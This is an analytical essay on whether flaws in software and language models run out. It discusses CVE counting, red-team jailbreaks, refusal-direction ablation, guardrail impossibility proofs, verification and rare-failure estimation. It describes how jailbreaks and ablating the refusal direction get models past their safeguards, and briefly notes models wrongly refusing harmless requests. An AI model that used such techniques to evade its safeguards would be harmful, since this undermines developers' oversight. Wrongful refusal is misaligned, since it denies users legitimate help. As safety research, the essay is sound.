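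The count also depends on what is treated as one flaw. All the modules come from five templates in the generator, so before the first run a developer could make the whole program safe with 16 repairs, eleven to the functions and five to the templates. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos count each module separately because it becomes its own software library, which a developer can patch without changing the others. That is a fair way to count independent repairs to existing modules, but it leaves out the template repairs that would prevent the flaws in all future modules.

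Their appeal to the CVE rules has a further problem. They argue that every vulnerability in the set qualifies for a CVE number and that the system doesn't distinguish accidental flaws from deliberate ones. But the rules forbid numbers for vulnerabilities built on purpose for education or research, and the program's header is marked "EDUCATIONAL PURPOSE ONLY". The official count for the Vulnerability Factory is therefore zero. The ban was already in the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.1.0*, the version in force when the proof appeared. This matters little to the mathematics, which would work with any reasonable definition of a vulnerability.

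The proof is more useful in practice as a description of software that writes software. Geer mentioned in the keynote web applications so large that only a machine could have written them, but could not say which way that would change the forecast. Mozilla's warning about AI-written code raises the same concern. By contrast, a finished language model's weights don't change while it answers questions, so the proof has no bearing on how many failures they contain.

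### What computability rules out

Spring reached a similar conclusion from the theory of what computers can calculate. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The same limit applies to finding vulnerabilities. Someone could end any program with a line that sends the customer database to a stranger. That line does harm only if the program reaches it, so a tool that could identify every vulnerability in every program could also determine which programs stop, and therefore no such tool can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

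Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state they can be in. Spring calculates that a program using 3.5 gigabytes of a phone's memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states. Cryptographers consider 10^77 possibilities too many to search. Spring adds that a program connected to the internet can read and write without limit, so the theoretical machine with infinite memory is a better model of it than a machine with limited memory. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are "essentially unlimited in practice".

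The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Turing's result shows that no single method can work for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program has no flaws of a particular kind. Spring's own example is a Windows component in which Microsoft eliminated many classes of vulnerability by proving the code correct. A program can also have an enormous number of states but few flaws. The photo viewer has more states than anyone could check but only two flaws, because each flaw covers a vast set of states that a single repair removes. Spring grants that an isolated machine with limited memory does not technically have infinitely many vulnerabilities.

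The paper also mistakenly treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". Mathematicians can match the programs that stop one to one with the whole numbers, even though no method can always recognise them. Undecidability does mean that no general-purpose tool can certify that arbitrary software has no flaws left. This supports Saxe's comparison with a murky lake, but it leaves open whether the number of flaws is falling.

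### Three ways to count a model's failures

There is no agreed unit for counting flaws in a model, and the choice of unit matters far more than it does for software. Microsoft's red team tricked a model by assuring it that a scam would harm no user. Suppose the trick works for any scam, and that there are 500 scams a user might ask for, 200 ways to word the reassurance and 20 languages to write in. Counting each failing prompt as a flaw gives 2 million. Grouping the prompts by type of scam, such as fake invoices or false romances, might give 25 failure regions. If the model fails every time because it takes the reassurance as proof that the request is harmless, there is only one internal mechanism to repair.

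| Unit | Nearest equivalent in software | Number in the example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing prompt | Crashing input | 2,000,000 | Rewording a prompt creates a new unit |
| Failure region | Group of similar crashes | 25 | The number depends on what people call similar |
| Internal mechanism | Root cause | 1 | Researchers must find it and show that changing it stops the failures |

Blocking 1,000 exact prompts would remove 0.05 percent of the first count and might leave the other two unchanged. Repairing the mechanism would reduce all three to zero. Anyone who claims that a model's failures are running out, or never will, therefore has to say what they are counting.

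What counts as one flaw also affects estimates of how many are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two samples and counting the fish that turn up in both. By the same method, if two teams each find 10 flaws and 8 are the same, the estimate is 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12 in total. Spring objects that this fails for fuzzers, because the two searches are not independent and it is not obvious when two crashes are the same flaw. The objection applies even more strongly to models. Two red teams that each write 1,000 jailbreaks will have almost no identical prompts, which suggests a practically endless supply. If they sort the same jailbreaks by technique, they may find that both teams used mostly the same ten techniques.

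Failing prompts are the easiest to count, but they are a poor measure of the pool for the same reason that crashing inputs are. Failure regions are better, though where to draw their borders is partly a matter of judgment. Internal mechanisms come closest to what software developers count, because a repair could remove them. But it is hard to tell when two failures have separate mechanisms. A programmer can usually point to the lines of code behind each of two bugs, while a model's developers can rarely identify the mechanisms behind two jailbreaks. Under the CVE convention for doubtful cases, the two jailbreaks would share one number only because nobody knows enough to separate them.

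Many jailbreaks might not get a CVE number. The CVE rules don't exclude AI, but they generally don't treat bypassing an inherently imperfect safeguard as a vulnerability. If training a model to refuse is such a safeguard, the CVE catalogue, which supplied much of the evidence about software, will contain little about how models fail.

### Do many failures share a cause?

Some of the best evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on few internal causes comes from research on refusal. As a model processes a prompt, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, averages a model's activations separately over harmful and harmless requests, then subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, written r.

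They then tested what r does. To remove it, they took out the part of each activation x that points along r (scaled to length 1):

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction r at every layer, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added r instead, the models refused harmless requests. The researchers concluded that this one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

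Later work found more structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. These cones appeared in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, two steps that the earlier work had combined. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

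*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction in the models' activations. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions increased refusals in much the same way. The researchers also found a core of finer features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to certain kinds.

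Removing the direction for safety refusals mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unanswerable or otherwise unsuitable ones. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. The 2024 result therefore still describes how easily someone can control refusal, but it does not fully explain what produces it.

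If failures share causes in the same way, a few repairs could remove many of them, including failures that nobody has found. Schneier valued class-level fixes in software for this reason, and models might offer more of them. But these experiments identify shared causes of refusing, and a jailbreak is a failure to refuse. Jailbreaks may have many different causes even if refusals share one. Similarly, if a building has one siren connected to 40 sensors, cutting the siren's wire silences every alarm, but burglars who get in unnoticed may each have slipped past a different sensor.

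Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests when it is most reasonable to hope that one repair will fix many failures. If a model detects that a request is harmful but answers anyway, the fault lies somewhere between detection and refusal, and one repair there might stop many jailbreaks. But when a disguise keeps the model from detecting the harm, there may be as many causes as there are kinds of disguise. Refusal is also only one behaviour. OpenAI's goblin metaphors show that a single cause in training can produce a habit across many answers, but one traced case can't establish how common such causes are.

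### Who decides what is a flaw

Even someone who fully understood a model's mechanisms would still have to decide which of its outputs count as failures. Some software flaws require no such decision. A program that writes past the end of its memory is faulty whether it runs a bank or a game. Saxe calls such bugs easy because finding and fixing them takes no knowledge of what the software is for or who should be allowed to use it. They are also common. Google and Microsoft have reported that about 70 percent of their vulnerabilities come from memory errors, according to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos.

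Other software flaws depend on what people intended. The CVE rules define a vulnerability partly as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy", and policies differ. Spring gives the example of a DNS server, which looks up the addresses of websites. Answering queries from anyone on the internet is correct for a server meant to be public, but a vulnerability in one meant for a single office. In Saxe's hospital database, the flaw likewise depends on an unwritten rule about who may search it. Sometimes people have not yet decided what the rule should be.

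Mathematical proof does not remove this dependence. Saxe imagines a program proven never to leak secrets as long as the data it receives is safe. The program downloads its data from trusted websites, and an attacker takes over one of them. The proof is still valid, but its condition no longer holds.

Standards also change. Under the CVE rules, a once-secure encryption method can become a vulnerability because computers have become faster, and sending data unencrypted can become one because attitudes have changed. In both cases the pool of flaws grows without any change to the code.

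Developers' intentions matter much more for models than for programs, because much of what developers mean to rule out is a matter of judgement. An answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in crisis. Refusing can also be a failure, and one of the 11 categories that Joad and colleagues studied consists of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Some failures are as clear as a memory error, such as giving working instructions for a nerve agent, but reasonable people will disagree about many other cases. A company can remove thousands of failures from its count by relaxing its policy, or add thousands by tightening it, without changing the model's weights.

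Saxe expects both software security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, to need approximate, good-enough engineering alongside formal guarantees. Programs and models both have flaws that can't be counted until people agree on what the system should do, but such flaws make up a larger share of a model's failures, which matters for forecasting whether they will run out. If memory errors make up most of a program's vulnerabilities, developers can track the decline of most of them without agreeing on what the program should do. A chatbot's developers need that agreement before they can count many of its failures.

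Because of this difference, the evidence that flaws persist applies more readily to models than the evidence that they run out. The flaws that declined in OpenBSD's old code were ones developers could identify and repair separately, and nobody has yet shown that a model's failures can be separated this way. The evidence for persistence requires only that people keep finding failures, including those that a new policy creates. It doesn't show that failures are infinite. The evidence that flaws run out would become more relevant if researchers could repair one internal mechanism and show that jailbreaks they had never seen stopped working. A model's failures, counted by mechanism, might then run out faster than the bugs in a browser.

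## Does the size of the input space make a model's failures inexhaustible?

People who doubt that a model's failures can run out often argue that a program has a limited number of bugs because its inputs are discrete, whereas a model's failures lie in a continuous input space. Since there is always another point between any two in such a space, they conclude that developers can never reach the last failure.

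For language models this is only partly true, because text is discrete. A model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 100,000, and converts each one into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates in a continuous space. Someone typing text can reach only the points that correspond to tokens, but someone who has the weights can also feed in the points between them. Images and sound are already close to continuous as inputs. Each colour value in an ordinary digital image has 256 possible levels, and the eye can rarely tell one level from the next.

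Models also don't have unusually many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token prompts. An ordinary program that opens one-megabyte files has far more possible inputs, because 8 million bits can form 2^8,000,000 different files, or about 10^2,408,240. Possible prompts outnumber those files only when the prompts reach about 482,000 tokens, a length that some current models accept.

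An image classifier and a photo viewer can open the same files. In the viewer described earlier, nearly all the crashes happened when a file's stated width was larger than the space reserved for it, so one added check stopped them. A classifier's mistakes come from millions of weights acting together, and nobody has a short condition that describes them. Failures can therefore run out despite a huge input space if a few root causes account for them, but not if each failing input needs its own repair, because even the 20-token prompts are far too many to repair one by one.

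### Failures can be rare and still be close

A better argument for inexhaustible failures is geometric and comes from research on the faint noise that fools image classifiers. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked how a classifier could be right almost all the time and still have a mistake close to almost every input.

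Suppose a model's inputs are the points on a sphere of radius 1, and it fails on 1 percent of them. The failures are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, that cap starts 0.98 above the equator, so most points are far from it.

On a sphere in 10,000 dimensions, each point has 10,000 coordinates whose squares add up to 1. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Height is just one of the coordinates, so nearly all the points lie within a few hundredths of the equator, and a cap that holds 1 percent of them has to start at a height of only 0.023. A typical point is about that far from a failure, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. Any other arrangement of the failures brings them closer still. In general:

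average distance to the nearest failure ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − failing share) / √(number of dimensions)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, 2.33 for 99 percent and 4.75 for 99.9999 percent. If developers cut the failing share from 1 percent to one in a million, the distance only about doubles, from 0.023 to 0.048. Mathematicians call the crowding around the equator "concentration of measure." Gilmer and colleagues took the key inequality from a 1977 paper on convex bodies.

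They also trained networks to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one slightly larger than the other. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet a deliberate search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. A simpler network with a design suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, so the geometry doesn't force a model to make mistakes. When the simpler network was trained on only a million examples, 325 of its 500 key parameters were wrong and a search could find mistakes, even though its estimated error rate was about 10^−20.

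The sphere is a poor model of real data. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7 percent of the images, and its errors were at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than geometry required. Better training might therefore push them farther away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, considers whether the sphere result explains the attacks that work in practice and concludes "likely not by itself".

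McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a similar limit for language models, even though their inputs are discrete, if each token in a prompt is drawn at random, independently of the others. On average, someone can turn a prompt of n tokens into a failing one by changing at most √(n × ln(1/failing share) / 2) tokens.

| Share of inputs that fail | Distance to a failure on the 10,000-dimensional sphere | Tokens to change in a random 10,000-token prompt |
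|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.023 | 152 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.037 | 215 |
| 1 in a million | 0.048 | 263 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.060 | 322 |

However, random tokens are gibberish. The prompts people send make up a tiny and very uneven part of the space, and the limit does not apply to them. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has developed an adequate mathematical model of the space of tokens and of the changes that preserve meaning. Until someone does, the geometric argument is a warning that rare failures may be close by, and researchers have to measure how close they are in each chatbot.

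### Two impossibility proofs

Two recent proofs seem to settle the matter for language models. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They give every prompt a danger score, call it safe if the score is below some threshold, and make four assumptions:

- The prompts form a connected space, without gaps, and include both safe and unsafe ones.
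- The danger score is continuous, so it never jumps between neighbouring prompts.
- The wrapper is continuous too, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, which preserves the model's usefulness.

Under these assumptions, no wrapper can bring every prompt below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof by computer, so any doubt is about the assumptions and what the conclusion means.

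Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But it can turn 0.6 into 0.4, 0.7 into 0.3, and so on, which makes every prompt safe except 0.5 itself. If the model's answer to that prompt is a polite refusal, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge it could be, the theorem holds even though the model never gives a harmful answer.

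To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, they have to assume that danger rises steeply beyond the threshold:

G > ℓ(K + 1)

G is the steepness of the danger score at the threshold, ℓ is the score's maximum rate of change along the paths on which the wrapper moves prompts, and K is the most the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts. All three are 1 in the example, so the example doesn't meet the condition.

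Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, a 25-by-25 grid that sorts prompts by how indirect they are and how much they appeal to authority. Their test prompts filled 82 of its cells. Their simulated wrapper met the condition, and the three cells that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did stay unsafe. But the wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that reduces danger, which no developer would choose. On the same map, a wrapper that jumped up to eight steps towards safe cells left no cells unsafe. The theorem does not apply to this wrapper because its jumps are not continuous.

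Real prompts also have gaps between them. Bhatt and colleagues reply that anyone can draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores, and the theorem then applies to the surface. But the point that the wrapper fails to fix may lie between two real prompts and so not be a prompt anyone could type. Their version for finite sets is more relevant to text. It shows that if a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A developer could accept that, for example by replacing every request for a scam with a request for advice on avoiding scams. The theorem doesn't address the hard part, which is recognising all the requests for scams. It also doesn't cover safety training, filters on the model's answers, or wrappers that simply reject a prompt.

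In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a broader result by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev: no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves this by adapting Gödel's theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. The proof assumes prompts of any length, unlimited computing power, and a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. The policy assumption is easy to satisfy, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words. The proof also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if someone supplies a valid proof of it.

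The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each prints at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could confirm such a statement when n is a billion. Then a program could search all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirmed the statement for some prompt, and print that prompt. Apart from its fixed instructions, the program would contain only the number n, which takes about 30 bits to write down. If n is large enough, the program is far shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This contradiction means that the checker can never confirm the statement for such an n, even where it is true.

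Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, a filter that blocks everything is finite and withstands every attack. Such a filter is useless, but the proof doesn't require the guardrails to let useful prompts through. The search program in the proof also works through a list of the forbidden prompts, which assumes that a program can already recognise them, as a perfect filter would have to. Vassilev's second version of the proof, for models that accept prompts of limited length, has the same gap.

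NIST's practical advice is sound even without the proof. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which a developer can achieve while many failures remain. NIST also points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works.

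The same caution applies to any proof that failures exist. If exactly one 20-token prompt in 10^100 caused a failure, a computer that tried a billion random prompts a second for ten billion years would get through about 3 × 10^26 of them and almost certainly miss it. Attackers do much better than random guessing because they use what they learn from earlier attempts. Their success therefore depends on how failures cluster and how much each attempt reveals about where to look next, and a proof that failures exist doesn't establish either of these.

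### What people can prove about programs and networks

Software has its own impossibility result, Rice's theorem, mentioned earlier. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to AI and concludes that nobody can build a general method for verifying that an advanced system is safe. It adds that the limits of real hardware don't avoid this problem, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no method can tell for every logical statement whether some finite structure satisfies it.

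As with programs, neither theorem rules out a proof about one particular system. A finished language model with a limited prompt length is a finite object, so in principle someone could check its response to every prompt. There are far too many prompts to check one by one, so a proof would have to cover many at once.

People have managed this for some programs. The best-known is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps a machine's other programs separate from each other. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification describes, and that the specification protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of code, and the proofs have since grown to more than a million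 lines. In 2021 the US military research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded.

The proof covers every input without listing them. A program that checks whether a number is too large divides all possible inputs into two groups, and a proof needs to deal with each group only once. Verification can therefore rule out whole classes of flaws, including flaws nobody has found, more completely than any other software fix. The seL4 project lists buffer overflows and memory leaks among these classes.

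The seL4 proofs still assume that the processor works correctly and that the code that starts the system is right. They don't yet cover versions that use several processor cores, or leaks through the timing of operations. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that the proofs are still a great gain, because people can examine a few specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. The effort of proving software correct limits how far the method can spread. Heiser reports that this effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a system with a specification a thousand times as long as seL4's would take about 11 million person-years, so most software will remain unverified unless proofs take far less effort.

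Researchers can verify neural networks too, but the proofs cover much less. A verifier starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every number the network calculates. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes x + (−x). The answer is always 0, but a simple verifier that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −2 to 2. It can narrow this by splitting x's range in half and checking each half, but for an image with 3,072 values, splitting every value's range once yields 2^3,072 pieces. Better verifiers keep track of how the numbers depend on each other and choose their splits carefully.

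In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared the leading tools for verifying neural networks and described such verification as an open problem. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million weights. There were also two vision transformers, which classify images with a design related to that of language models. Their creators had to shrink them so much that they classified only about 60 percent of test images correctly.

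| | seL4 | Vision transformers in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code | 68,000 to 76,000 weights |
| Inputs one proof covers | Everything the kernel can receive | One image, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 |
| What the proof establishes | The code follows its specification | The label stays the same |
| What it leaves open | Faulty hardware, timing leaks, several cores | Larger changes and every other image |

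A language model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards, but it is more than 100,000 times the size of those transformers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that most defences of language models, including the usual training on human feedback, don't yet have provable guarantees. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates for individual prompts, but they cover random rewordings that preserve the meaning, not changes an attacker picks.

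The gap may narrow. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, in two months under the direction of two researchers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that people will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights. Even then, someone will have to state each property precisely, which is easy for "the label stays the same" but much harder for "the answer is not harmful".

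### Failure as a probability

So far, we have assumed that a given input either always fails or never does. This is true of the photo viewer, because a file that crashes it today will crash it tomorrow. But a language model usually picks each token at random according to its calculated probabilities, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1 to 27.1 percent.

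A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens, any prompt can in theory lead to any answer. This undermines the idea of counting failing prompts, because strictly speaking nearly every prompt can fail, and no repair will change that. Developers can still reduce the rate of failure. If a model fails once in a million answers and gives a billion answers a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day, and a repair that halves the rate prevents 500 of those failures. The rate also affects how many tries an attack takes. An attacker whose prompt works once in 10,000 tries has to send it 10,000 times on average.

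Low failure rates are hard to measure. If a model passes 2,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 1.5 million failures in a billion uses. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that seeing no failures does not amount to measuring a rate. They cite recent safety reports with such results, including a figure of 0.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

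Both groups get around the problem by making the failure more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect its harmful answers, and then correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the request. Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the change that safety fine-tuning made to a model's token probabilities, and continue in that direction beyond the original model until failures are frequent enough to count. They then use those results to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000.

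These methods measure known prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst prompt that a model will meet once it is in use, which may be riskier than anything in the test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model fails and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given level falls roughly linearly as that level rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by about the same factor.

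For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will fail about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

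Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of failure among 90,000 prompts, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. They assumed that test prompts and real-use prompts come from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

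That assumption can easily fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that appears once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will include about 100. If the model is much worse at handling that kind, its results on ordinary prompts don't show it. For all eleven models in an experiment with real prompts marked as toxic, the Jones method underestimated the highest probability of an answer starting with an offensive word.

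Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training aimed directly at that risk did. Software developers can't similarly adjust a browser so that its common bugs predict its rare ones.

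Forecasts like these support a limited version of the view that failures run out. Brady and colleagues showed that a program can become steadily more reliable while most of its obscure flaws remain, and a model's failure rate can fall in the same way for ordinary users. An attacker, however, chooses prompts outside the range that developers have tested, so the evidence that bugs persist applies better to attacks. This is because proofs about large models are weak, not because there are so many possible inputs. The developers of seL4 can rule out buffer overflows for every input at once, but nobody can yet do the same for any kind of harmful answer from a large language model. This difference favors the evidence for persistence only modestly, because most software has no such proof either.

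## Does a repair stay where it is made?

A repair is least likely to add new flaws when it changes only the behaviour the developer wanted to correct. Programmers have spent decades organising their code to keep side effects of repairs rare, but training does not organise a model's weights for that purpose.

### A bounds check and a pair of weights

Programmers divide a large program into modules. Each module does one job and exchanges data with the others through an interface, a fixed definition of what goes in and what comes out. If a programmer rewrites the inside of a module without changing its interface, the rest of the program should keep working. Programmers also keep regression tests, which are inputs with known right answers, and rerun them after each change to check whether anything has stopped working.

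If the photo viewer described earlier has room for 4,096 pixels in a row, the missing width check takes one line:

if width > 4096, reject the file

For a file with a width of 4,096 or less, the program follows the same instructions as before, plus one comparison. The developer therefore knows, without testing any of those files, that they will still open. If the developer types 4,069 by mistake, the program will reject some good photographs, but anyone who reads the line can work out which ones.

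Now take a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂. It gives each prompt a danger score and refuses if the score reaches 1:

score = w₁ × (how dangerous the words are) + w₂ × (how far the prompt asks for instructions)

Both weights start at 0.4. A request for help with poisoning someone rates 1 on both counts and scores 0.8, so the model wrongly answers it. Training corrects this by raising each weight in proportion to its input. If the developer aims for a score of 1.2, both weights rise to 0.6, and the model refuses. A parent's question about how to store dangerous cleaning products rates 1 and 0.8. Its score rises from 0.72 to 1.08, so the model now refuses that too. The developer didn't intend this second change, which happened because both scores depend on the same two weights.

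For a poisoning request A and any other prompt B, the side effect is:

change at B = change at A × (A · B) / (A · A)

A · B means multiplying the two prompts' ratings pair by pair and adding the results. Here the change is 0.4 × 1.8 / 2, or 0.36. It is zero only if A · B is zero, which means the two prompts have no overlap in the model's ratings. Overlap can also be useful, since it raises the scores of similar poisoning requests that nobody has tested.

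The formula holds approximately for small changes to a large network if each prompt's ratings are replaced by a list of how strongly each weight affects the model's answer. With billions of weights, two prompts' lists can have little in common, so repairing the model's answers to requests about poisoning may hardly affect its answer to a question about French grammar. The harmless prompts that most resemble the failure are most at risk.

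### How often software repairs go wrong

Kane's list of beliefs about ordinary software includes the belief that a fixed bug does not return. Bruce Schneier made a similar point in an April 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, writing that a defender who patches a vulnerability can deny it to attackers forever. He also notes that large organisations test updates before installing them, because an update might break the underlying system.

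*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined 4,080 security fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. The study collected the fixes by following links from 80,741 entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database to public records of code changes. About 7 percent of the fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability, and nearly 5 percent harmed the software. The 7 percent figure may be too low, because an incomplete fix looks complete until somebody finds what it missed.

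Li and Paxson also compared the security fixes with more than 6,000 ordinary bug fixes from the same projects. The security fixes changed less code, and the changes were closer together. They cite an earlier study of three open-source projects, which found that over a quarter of bug fixes of all kinds needed more than one patch. The evidence about vulnerabilities running out therefore comes from some of the most local repairs programmers make.

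These error rates would slow depletion only slightly. If 7 percent of fixes remove nothing and another 5 percent each add a new vulnerability, every 100 fixes still shrink the pool by 88. The pool that settled at 200 flaws in the earlier example would instead settle at about 227. This calculation is pessimistic because much of the harm that Li and Paxson counted may not have involved new vulnerabilities.

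Some repairs fail because they fix a bug in only one place. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection* (2025), a study of incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel, found three common causes. Some developers were misled by the superficial signs of a crash, some introduced a new error, and some fixed one module without checking similar ones for the same mistake. A search based on the last cause found two more cases in the kernel. A local patch avoids breaking other modules but leaves copies of the bug elsewhere unfixed.

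Repairs written by AI have a worse record so far. The 1Password study mentioned earlier, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, sorts 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities into five outcomes, one of which is a complete fix that also wrongly changes what the program does. The share of clean fixes varied widely between vulnerabilities, and some prompts deliberately contained wrong information, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the results of careful use. But the results do show why Lbath and colleagues treat passing tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch.

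### The outages of November 2026

Within one week in November 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams services failed in more than 70 countries, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every flight in the United States, Chase customers could not access their money, and Apple's payment and storage services went down. Many people blamed rushed patching. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the National Security Agency had also blamed it when speaking to members of Congress.

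The number of patches makes the explanation plausible. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A security executive quoted in the article said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

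The evidence that fixing security vulnerabilities caused the recent outages is thin. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the causes that the affected organisations gave. At the FAA, workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. None of the three mentioned a security patch. Mark Giles, who heads research at the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, told Gioino (2026), in *The whole internet screams at once*, that the timing looked like a bit of a coincidence. Downdetector's figures show that outages have become less common since about 2022, but they don't show what caused them.

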